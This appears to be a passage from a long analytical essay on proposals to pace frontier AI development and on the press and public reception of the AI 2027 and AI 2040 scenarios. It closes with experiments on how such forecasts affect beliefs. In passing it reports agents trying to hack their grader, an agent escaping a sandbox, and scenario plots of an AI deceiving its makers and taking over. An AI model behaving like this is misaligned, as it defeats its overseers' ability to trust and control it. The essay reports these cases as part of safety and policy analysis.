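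Kaplan thinks this shift would itself be dangerous, since scaling up reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path". The Hugging Face incident, in which agents tried to hack their grader, gives some reason to agree, because training that rewards high scores can teach a model to cheat.

Comparing companies is also difficult. Each developer tests its models on its own private code, and some code is easier to predict. Developers also divide text into fragments differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If the first divides the file into 100 fragments and the second into 90 longer ones, their average losses are 0.90 and 1.00. The second looks worse by more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. OpenAI changed how it divides text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so even its own trend may not be fully consistent. Measuring loss per character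 on a shared test would solve part of this problem, but developers would have to keep the test secret, because a model that had trained on it would score too well.

Some of these objections apply to a simpler proposal than the one OpenAI made. By Kaplan's own account, Pachocki suggested limits based on loss and other measurements, which could include tests of finished models. The first limit would also depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. The larger gap is in enforcement. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called their proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair until someone specifies a limit, but it is too harsh on the idea of having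 one.

### Signs that competition continues

OpenAI says that in its September pause it stopped training and testing its best models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running AI safely, and that this came "at a real competitive cost". The pause may well have hurt its competitive position, but OpenAI's figures show that it changed the longer trend little, and the company was still improving its models faster than in most earlier years. Its initial training began to improve again with GPT-5.3, after years of little change. Mowshowitz calls the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 a huge leap, and OpenAI has an unreleased model that scores even better.

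Anthropic's delay likewise affects only a future model, and its current models remain on sale. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that, eleven days before announcing the delay, the company raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Anthropic can now buy many more chips, and it has new shareholders who expect it to grow.

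Secrecy is another sign of rivalry. Anthropic removed more than half of METR's most informative evidence because it might help other developers speed up. That is partly a safety concern, since a method that spread to every company would accelerate the whole field, and partly a commercial one, since a rival that knows what works can skip experiments that would fail. Outsiders can't tell how much each concern mattered.

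OpenAI was more open about its loss figures, which it had tracked privately since at least 2019. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve twelve days after OpenAI published its own. This is encouraging, but the companies gave up fairly little, because a loss curve shows how good a company's models are without showing how to build them. Publishing the curves could even add to the pressure, since in Armstrong and colleagues' model rivals often take fewer precautions once they know how close the race is.

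None of the commitments so far binds a Chinese developer. The companies that signed Trump's accord are American, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses apply only to themselves. If David Sacks was right in June that the American lead was six to nine months, a six-week delay would use up between a sixth and a quarter of it, provided Chinese companies didn't slow down. The loss might be smaller, because Chinese developers seem to learn partly from American models and would have less to learn from if new ones came out later.

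Anyone could check an open model against a perplexity limit by downloading the weights and running the test, as Ivanov did with code and text from the web. Enforcing the limit would be much harder, because nobody can take back all the copies of a model once a developer has published it.

### Slowing down alone, and slowing down together

A company can evidently slow down alone for a few weeks. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares, which had fallen below their offering price of $83 the week before, rose by about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day it announced the delay. One morning of trading is weak evidence, and investors may have liked the delay because it was so short. They might react very differently to a pause of a year.

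As progress speeds up, developers who wait also fall further behind, because rivals make more progress each week. Altman and Brockman say that shared rules are needed so that cautious developers don't fall behind. They don't want to end competition, which they credit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Amodei similarly rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In Part 2 he responds to the worry about China by arguing that the United States has enough of an advantage to take precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and supports the three bills Amodei backs for this purpose, including one on chip security.

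But American companies may not be free to make such a deal among themselves. In his September essay, Amodei called some of the most useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a promise to hold back better models could look like such an agreement. A law requiring everyone to slow down would avoid the problem. Companies could also adopt the same limits separately, as Pachocki proposes, but they would have little reassurance because any of them could abandon its limits at any time.

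Any agreement also has to be verifiable. Amodei relies on embedded evaluators to check compliance, and Anthropic has begun working with some. But as METR's redacted assessment showed, evaluators may be unable to publish much of what they see, so a rival deciding whether to slow down would have to trust the evaluators' word. That may be enough between American companies if they accept the same evaluators, but it would hardly be enough between the United States and China.

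Plan A, the deal between the two countries in AI 2040 that delays superintelligence by about ten years, relies on inspecting chips instead. Inspectors can count chips without knowing how either country trains its models, so neither has to reveal its best methods. Counting chips doesn't remove the need to check what they are doing, but it makes a secret project much smaller and slower.

Plan A also offers China more than Amodei does, since it would turn a race that China is losing into a tie. Amodei wants to seek agreement on safety while keeping export controls, and says a coordinated slowdown could preserve America's lead. China seems to have less reason to accept a deal that keeps it behind, unless it fears losing control of AI more than losing the race. For now, the American president isn't willing to negotiate either version.

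### Who gains from a slower race

Calls for restraint from a leading company invite suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow. The company was preparing its share offering, had just had two profitable quarters, and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf argues that even if Amodei is sincere, the industry shouldn't be left to regulate itself.

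A slowdown could protect a leader's position, and costly safety rules could keep smaller rivals out. But Altman and Elon Musk, who run competing companies, responded favorably to the first essay. If pacing mainly helped Anthropic, they would have had good reason to object, though praising an essay commits them to very little. Some details of Amodei's proposals are also inconvenient for Anthropic. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than Congress does, and he opposes letting companies escape liability for harm by showing they complied with the rules.

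Amodei's defense is that a successful, careful company improves the whole industry. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, and says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks this is true only some of the time. He also objects that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be safe, and that by Amodei's own account a company can set an example without being in first place.

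The charge of self-interest is a better argument against letting Anthropic set the pace than against pacing itself. Amodei's second essay calls for speed limits written into law and doesn't ask for Anthropic to set them. He and Karpf therefore agree that voluntary promises aren't enough, but the accord that the White House and the companies signed in September is voluntary.

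## What commentators and politicians made of the scenarios

AI 2027 came out in April 2025, well before METR measured an acceleration at Anthropic, and it got more attention than its authors expected. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the response was at roughly the 90th percentile of his expectations. Within a few weeks, Kokotajlo and colleagues counted almost a million visitors to the website and 166,000 views of an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI, and Kokotajlo appeared on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. One YouTube host went through the scenario page by page, asked viewers for their opinions and got 575 comments.

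In May 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo. The transcript, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), also has the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". The accompanying newsletter, *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?* (Douthat, 2025), was more careful. Douthat gave three reasons to take "a radical forecast" seriously and explained that the forecast ends in a choice between two futures.

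A week later, Douthat released an interview with Vice President JD Vance. They had met in Rome after the inauguration of Pope Leo XIV, according to Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Vance told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," according to Faster, Please! He worried that AI could put an end to cybersecurity, make bank accounts unsafe and disrupt communications from space. These worries are serious but much milder than the takeover in the race ending, and the fact that Vance read the scenario doesn't mean he accepted its dates. Mowshowitz, in *AI #117*, praised Vance's thoughts on AI and told readers to write their own essays, since someone like the Vice President might read them.

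### Arguments about the plot

Many early critics accepted the idea of a scenario but disputed what happens in it. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought Kokotajlo and colleagues underestimated China, the public's anger at AI that can hack by itself, and the gap between benchmark scores and real work. Max Harms, a writer on AI risk, expected several companies to race closely, with no clear leader, and to release their advanced models. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that even a lead of a few months would become a large gap in capability during an intelligence explosion.

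They also defended their forecast that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in 2027. They argued that the results of Gallup's poll are hard to shift, since only 1% had named climate change the month before. Their largest numerical error turned out to concern public attention to AI.

Some critics thought outside events would slow AI development. Analyst Azeem Azhar calculated that President Trump's tariffs could make a leading AI data center 15% to 17% more expensive. The authors answered that the compute used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, so the delay would probably be a few months at most. If spending stays the same, a 17% higher price delays a training run of a given size by about six weeks. Tariffs alone were therefore a weak objection, though the authors agreed that a recession could matter more.

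A reader called Yitzi wrote an alternative scenario in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the explosion into the 2030s. The authors thought this could happen. Suppose each shock has a 30% chance and they are independent. A forecaster who writes down the most likely outcome for each one will leave all three out of the story, but the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

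A scenario that follows the most likely event at each step can leave out delays, even when some delay is likely overall. This is one reason the authors' median dates were later than the dates in their story.

The researcher Wei Dai asked why Agent-4, which is extremely capable and could predict that OpenBrain would catch it, does so little to prevent this. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He suggested that Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at office politics, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 noticed. He added that readers could take the objection as a reason to doubt the hopeful slowdown ending. The objection does little to make the other ending seem less likely.

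AI 2027 also offered to bet against sceptics. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that, as of April 2028, AI 2027 would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. Kulveit wins $100 if he is right and pays $800 if he is wrong, so the bet makes sense only if he is at least 89% sure. Most of the other offers were about whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028, so AI 2027 looked for bets on what would follow if it did.

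### Fiction presented as research

Other critics objected to the format. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, the journalist Jasmine Sun summarizes several of their objections and then puts them to Kokotajlo. Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang argued that AI 2027 uses its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable and hides how much people can still influence. They compared it to Kim Stanley Robinson's climate novel *The Ministry for the Future*. Ben Recht argued that forecasts mix evidence with advocacy because forecasters frame them to advance their own goals.

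Kokotajlo replied that most fiction is meant to entertain or to prove a point, while his team wrote down what it thought would happen. Sun, who doubts many of the predictions, found this believable because people who attach dates to their published predictions are easy to mock later.

Some parts of the story are better researched than others. Sun pointed out that the team published long forecasts about chips and takeoff speeds but none about politics, although much of the plot depends on it. Kokotajlo said they had asked people in Washington what they expected, but "nobody knows", so they picked a best guess. In an early draft, California's 2024 AI safety bill became law, which didn't happen. In the published story, Vance wins the 2028 presidential election, though the team wasn't confident he would run. The comparison with a novel is reasonable for events like these, but much less fair to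 the forecasts of computing power, which readers can check against published data.

### A misleading impression of certainty

The blogger titotal, whose technical critique led the team to correct its model, also argued that the scenario gave a false impression of certainty. Kokotajlo told Sun that the chance of "literally this scenario happening is extremely small", and that people sometimes took the team to be more confident than it was, though he thought most readers didn't make that mistake. But Lifland later told AXRP that the title had helped focus people on the arrival date more than the team had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the authors' median.

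Kokotajlo's remedy was more scenarios, so that readers would see many possible futures. The team's contest drew only about 15 entries, most of which he considered poor. In one, the world was normal until a superintelligence suddenly broke out of a data center. In another, a speech by the Pope led to global government. Kokotajlo most wanted detailed scenarios from people at AI companies who expected everything to go well, but few of them wrote any. The disclaimers were accurate, but most readers had only one detailed scenario to go by, and its title included a year.

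### Helping the companies it warns about

A forecast that AI will soon be powerful enough to take over the world is also good advertising for the companies building it. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) introduced AI 2027 by remarking that bold claims are the best way to get attention in technology. Kokotajlo himself worried that companies would put the scenario in their pitches to investors, then use the money to go faster. He also expected them to cite it as an excuse for cutting corners on safety, arguing that China or a less careful rival would otherwise win. He said this kept him awake at night a bit.

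He argued in defense that companies would find another justification if AI 2027 didn't exist. AI companies and their investors were indeed already citing China to argue for funding and against regulation. But a well-known scenario by a former OpenAI employee who has criticized the company could be more persuasive than a company's own sales pitch.

Kokotajlo also argued that the benefits of warning people were worth the risk. He compared staying silent to not telling passengers that their bus is heading for a cliff, for fear that the driver will accelerate. Whether a warning helps depends on who hears it. A worried public might demand that companies slow down, but an official who mainly notices how close China is in the story might conclude that America should speed up. Nobody has shown that AI 2027 made either response more common.

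Sun said the forecast could also fulfil itself if AI models learned from stories about AI takeovers in their training data and behaved accordingly. Kokotajlo took this less seriously. He argued that if a few stories could make an AI dangerous, its developer would understand it so poorly that something else would probably go wrong anyway. He compared this to finding raccoons in the machinery of a moon rocket, where the engineers should remove the raccoons but the astronauts still shouldn't board.

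### Common ground with the sceptics

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change the economy over decades, became the best-known opponents of AI 2027. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, has a section on why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. But in November 2025 they published a list of eleven points on which they agree with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* grew out of a workshop in July, where Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought the whole group together and wrote the first draft.

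Both sides expect AI to behave like a normal technology until the arrival of what they call strong AGI, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans. Until then, they expect people to move to other tasks as AI takes over some of theirs. They also agree that the results would not be normal at all if strong AGI arrived within the next decade. They expect AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks soon, but would not be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

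They also agreed on several policies:

- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures and let independent auditors test their models.
- AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons.
- Governments should build up enough expertise to follow what the industry is doing, and should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

The main remaining disagreement is about what could lead to strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has to learn from use in the real world, which limits how fast it can improve, and they expect people to outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. AI 2027 argues that automated research could produce strong AGI much sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis could be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI succeeds in improving itself.

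The agreement about dates didn't last long. Both sides thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the AI 2027 team agreed "only barely", with medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Within a year, their project gave a 35% to 65% chance of AI that outperforms top experts before 2028. The group had also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science by itself in early 2029. AI had done so, at least in mathematics, by September 2026, when it solved a Millennium Prize problem. The policy agreements hold up better because they don't depend on when strong AGI arrives.

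### Later dates reported as a retreat

When the AI Futures Project released its new model at the end of 2025, several publications presented Kokotajlo as a prophet of doom who had changed his mind. The Guardian's story, which the Irish Examiner ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, begins by saying that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". On January 7, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a "Leading AI Doomsayer". Inc's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) went furthest, claiming that he had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and now expected superintelligence in 2034.

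In AI 2027, OpenBrain builds a superhuman coder in March 2027, and this is still its best AI in April. Only one of the two endings has superintelligence arriving that December and humanity dying in mid-2030. Lifland told AXRP that he gave less than a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, and that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

AI Futures Project published a correction listing further mistakes. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the authors' old most likely year with dates from the new model that were closer to medians. They had also attributed the dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although the site used Lifland's inputs by default, and his led to later dates. Comparing like with like makes the revision look much smaller:

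| What is compared | April 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | End of 2030 |
| Inc's version | End of the world in April 2027 | Superintelligence in 2034 |

The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, and the authors were partly responsible for the confusion. They admitted they hadn't displayed their old medians or new most likely years very prominently. The website stated beside the graphs whose inputs it used, but journalists had good reason to assume the project's best-known member was speaking for it. The project has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default.

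The revision also looks small compared with earlier ones. By the project's reconstruction, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Both had brought their dates forward by decades before delaying them by a few years.

The press also gave a misleading reason for the change. In Briefly's extract from the Guardian's story, *Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist, said that many people were pushing their dates back as they realized how uneven AI's abilities were. That may have been true of others, but the AI Futures Project had changed its dates mainly because it corrected its model. By April, the dates were moving earlier again, and Kokotajlo and colleagues subtitled their update "We told you we'd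 be updating in both directions!"

FutureSearch looked back more favorably, finding an "unnerving number of parallels" between AI 2027 and real events after a year. For example, AI 2027 had the Defense Department increasing its contracts with OpenBrain in early 2026, and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. But FutureSearch acknowledged that it couldn't count how many details were right, and it wasn't a neutral judge because it had contributed forecasts to AI 2027. Readers who look for parallels also tend to find them, so this is a weaker test than the AI 2027 team's scoring of its own numerical forecasts.

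### Earlier dates reported as a confession

After the November 2026 update, press coverage suggested that forecasters had not been alarmed enough, whereas in January it had presented them as too alarmed. Nine days after the update appeared, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported on the military news site Defense One that, according to experts, "superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year".

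This headline was closer to what the forecasters had said. Lifland and colleagues said their model had been wrong, and "may" reflects their uncertainty. But their main forecast for 2027 was a Superhuman AI Researcher, which only has to be good at AI research. They gave only roughly even odds that AI would beat top experts in every field by the end of that year, and superintelligence would have to be far better than that. The headline also left out their condition that nobody deliberately slows down, which they considered essential because they wrote the post partly to call for a pause.

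Like journalists, Tadepalli (2026) simplified the update to a prediction of superintelligence in 2027, then argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people were changing their minds too quickly. Many people with later forecasts accept that AI research could be automated soon but doubt that this would quickly lead to AI that beats experts in every field, because data from other fields may be hard to collect. Tadepalli argued that METR's findings on how fast AI was automating AI research give these people no reason to drop that doubt. This argument is a good reason to be less confident about the broader forecast than about automated research.

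Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that anyone who changed their mind a lot because of METR's report had probably misjudged the evidence before. He noted that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He also supported a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then read the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report, which would do more to settle the argument than more forecasts based on the public version.

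### How people received Plan A

AI Futures Project tried to prevent similar misunderstandings of AI 2040. Its announcement called Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction" and explained that the title referred to the year in which the plan's delay ends. Astral Codex Ten introduced it as a wish list and a road map. Reporters generally understood the distinction. Axios' *First look* (2026), the first news report, described it as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040.

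Short summaries of Plan A left out important parts of it. Under the plan, AI keeps improving for years, up to a shared limit, but Axios reduced the advice to "slow everything down", and Semafor described a temporary pause in frontier research while the industry prepares for safe development. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and argued that people have to avoid AI's dangers if they want to enjoy the growth it could bring.

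Semafor reported that accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, dismissed the plan because they reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. But the plan's argument doesn't depend on that idea, because delay can be worthwhile even if disaster is only fairly likely. Lifland himself put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%.

In *ai 2040 plan a thread*, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum said they had always struggled to understand who these scenarios were for, and suspected that much of Plan A was too "out there" to persuade politicians. Vance's remark shows that a senior politician will at least read a strange scenario about AI. Plan A requires much more than that, because an American president would have to agree to a tie with China, and Trump has rejected calls even to work with China on AI safety.

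## What forecasts told as stories do to readers' beliefs

Almost a million people visited AI 2027's website within weeks, and Vice President Vance read the scenario, but this doesn't show that it changed anyone's beliefs. Comparing readers with non-readers wouldn't show that either, because people who already expect rapid AI progress are more likely to read such a story. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people read. Researchers have run several on related questions, though none of those described below used AI 2027 or a similar story.

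### Details that make an event seem likelier

Each detail a writer adds to a story lowers the chance that all of it comes true. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often judge a more detailed account to be more likely. In their best-known example, participants read about Linda, who had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations in college, and ranked several statements about her by how likely they were. People tended to rank it more likely that Linda was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. The first statement can't be more likely than the second, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

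Because participants might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist, Tversky and Kahneman ran a version in which each person ranked five statements that included only one of the two, so nobody could contrast them. According to Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, the 86 participants gave the feminist bank teller an average rank of 3.3 and the plain bank teller 4.4, where 1 is the most likely.

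Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an online essay, describes an experiment with 115 analysts at a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave higher estimates, even though a suspension after an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason. A companion essay, *Burdensome Details*, concludes that the second group should have cut its estimates at least fourfold.

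However, the second group may have been better informed. Suppose the true chance of a suspension is 0.5%, of which 0.4% comes from an invasion of Poland and 0.1% from everything else. Forecasters who don't think of Poland will answer 0.1%, while those who read about an invasion will answer 0.4%. The 0.4% answer is correct for the question asked, and the 0.1% answer is too low because those forecasters missed the most likely cause. This defense doesn't apply to the Linda problem, because being a feminist gives Linda no reason to become a bank teller. That detail only makes the statement fit her description better.

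AI 2027 contains both kinds of detail. Someone who had never considered that AI might speed up its own development could reasonably think a takeover more likely after reading how it might happen. The committee's six-to-four vote explains much less. A reader who finds the takeover more believable because of the exact count is making the same mistake people make in the Linda problem.

The Linda result has replicated well, but not every similar example has. In 2021, Leung, Wong and colleagues repeated a later version of the experiment with 1,032 people, using Linda and a second character, James. They found the effect for Linda but not for James, so it depends on the material, and a particular AI scenario may not produce it. Tversky and Kahneman also found that people make the mistake much less often when asked how many people in a group fit each description. Scenario writers could likewise ask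 readers in how many of 100 possible futures a takeover happens, and in how many it happens the way the scenario describes.

### Making a risk feel closer

A story might also affect readers by making a distant risk feel personal. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments on other policy issues. The first had 1,007 adult participants. One group spent about six minutes writing, with suggestions from an AI system, about their own lives in a future where they had to wait 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut training grants. A second group read a story about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment. A third used the AI system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites, and its prewritten story came from a NATO workshop.

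The table gives the differences between groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. The last column is the second minus the first:

| Outcome | Personal story vs. fixed story | Personal story vs. unrelated writing | Fixed story vs. unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness of the risk, science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Closeness of the risk, satellites | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
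| Policy support, science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| Policy support, satellites | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.13 |

AI 2027 is a fixed story, so the last column is the most relevant. The fixed stories made the risks feel about half a standard deviation closer. If answers follow a bell curve, the typical reader felt closer to the risk than about 69% of the people who had written about something else. But the fixed stories barely changed support for policies. These estimates are rough, because Ashkinaze and colleagues designed the experiments to test the personal version, and the story about the girl described the benefits of research rather than the harm from cuts.

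The personal version made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount, but it changed views on satellites a lot and views on science funding only slightly. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this difference because satellite security is less politically divisive. For science funding, the effect on policy support came almost entirely from people who knew little about the subject. AI policy was also unfamiliar to many Americans in 2025 but has since become more politically contested, so a scenario might change fewer minds now than it did then.

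Absorption in the story, which psychologists call "narrative transportation", seems to have mattered less than personal relevance. Ashkinaze and colleagues had designed their system to encourage absorption. The personal stories absorbed participants more than the fixed ones only to the extent that they made the issue feel closer. More absorbed participants supported the policies more, but this may be because people who already care about an issue find stories about it more absorbing.

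### Telling people that AI is near

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of a forecast's date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. One group read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, another by 2030 and a third by 2060, while the fourth got no forecast. The texts described experts predicting that AI and robots could replace workers from software engineers to nurses, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

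Together, the three forecasts made people more concerned about technological unemployment. Readers also predicted that automation might come somewhat sooner. But the forecasts did not change support for job retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation, and earlier dates generally had no more effect than later ones. Individually, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing jobs. Menon and Zhang suggest that readers may have found it more credible than a claim that disruption was imminent.

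This was a fairly sensitive test. If the four groups were the same size, each had about 610 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between two of them. Menon and Zhang could easily have missed a smaller effect, but a short warning with an early date evidently didn't change people's politics much. They ran the survey in March 2024, when far fewer people had seen AI do skilled work, so the same forecasts might be more believable now.

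### Articles and a talk about AI risk

Longer warnings have had clearer effects. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including one that compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterward, they had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing.

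Hou and colleagues report the strength of the evidence as a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if opinions changed than if they did not. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for opinions on AI's effect on society, which is overwhelming evidence of a change, and 37 for confidence in safety testing. The safety testing result is less reliable because participants answered different questions before and after reading. If the later questions were more likely to prompt answers that expressed doubt, confidence would seem to fall even if nobody had changed their mind.

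The warnings clearly made people feel worse about AI, but it is less clear that they convinced anyone of a particular danger. Readers of the articles were no more likely to expect AI to replace human workers, and the evidence on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive. The second result matters for AI 2027 because its race ending depends on humans losing control of AI.

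In the main part of the same study, Hou and colleagues gave 718 other people neutral articles about AI and varied only whether the language made AI sound human. This had little or no effect. Describing an AI as if it had thoughts and wishes therefore probably wouldn't change readers' views of a scenario much by itself, though a story about Agent-4 deceiving its makers also describes harmful actions, which the neutral articles did not.

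In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued to an audience at Harvard that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed the argument and objections to it with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, then took questions. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience beforehand and afterward how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Responses from 89 of the roughly 180 attendees could be matched across both surveys.

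Their median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the effect look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose by just six percentage points, and 61% of participants gave the same answer both times. Newcomers changed their minds most:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
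|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The experts' figure comes from only two people, so it is very weak evidence that the talk made experts less worried. The pattern among the others fits what Ashkinaze and colleagues found about science funding, where people who knew little about the issue also changed their views most. If the same pattern holds for scenarios, they could influence a politician new to AI much more easily than a regular reader of AI forecasts.

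The people who came to the Harvard talk were probably more open to its argument than most, since it was based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even before the talk, their median estimate was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, though the researchers weren't asked to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. Some of the audience may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though they answered anonymously. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and they didn't ask again weeks later, so nobody knows whether the change lasted.

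A sentence with a date, a set of articles and a live talk don't take people through years of connected events, as a scenario does. At Harvard, people could also ask the speaker questions. These results make it plausible that AI 2027 made some readers more worried, but they can't show how much of that effect would come from its story rather than its arguments.

### The gap between AI developers and the public

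People who build AI already have very different expectations from everyone else. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared Anthropic's staff with American adults:

| Expectation for 2030 | US adults or workers | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of the respondent's current work | 5% | Over 50% |

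The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, so they disagreed mainly about how fast it would improve, which is the kind of belief AI 2027 tries to change. Sacher and colleagues think the difference comes from the groups' different experience of AI's abilities. That is plausible, since Anthropic's staff use the best models every day. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to apply for a job there, and employees have a financial reason to believe in the company's future. The survey can't separate these explanations, and it had no question about whether respondents had read a scenario.

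Sacher and colleagues' survey method slightly affects the gap. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed summary in Korean, reports that 10,980 adults from an online panel and 1,334 employees answered in August. Depending on the question, between 12% and 21% of the adults chose "don't know", and the percentages exclude them. Including them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Employees could skip questions but had no "don't know" option.

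When the polling company asked 7,613 adults the same questions in late September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44%. Public expectations can evidently shift by several points in a month without an experiment. Researchers who had asked people to read AI 2027 in August and surveyed them again in September might have mistaken such a shift for an effect of the scenario.

### How to test a scenario directly

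A direct test would need at least four randomly chosen groups:

- One reads a scenario such as AI 2027.
- One reads the same forecasts and arguments as a plain report, with no plot.
- One reads an equally vivid story in which AI progress slows down.
- One reads a story of the same length about something else.

The difference between the scenario's effect and the plain report's would show the effect of telling the forecast as a story. If the story about a slowdown lowered people's estimates as much as AI 2027 raised them, that would suggest readers were following whichever story they were given. The group given the unrelated story would serve as a control for changes in public opinion during the experiment.

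Researchers would have to ask about the broad outcome and the detailed path separately. In each group, some participants could estimate the chance that AI takes control from humans by 2035, while others estimate the chance that this happens after China steals an American model. If the second estimate was higher than the first only among people who had read AI 2027, the scenario's details would be making that path seem too likely. They should also ask about policies, such as whether America should slow down or try to beat China, because Kokotajlo worries that his scenario could encourage a race.

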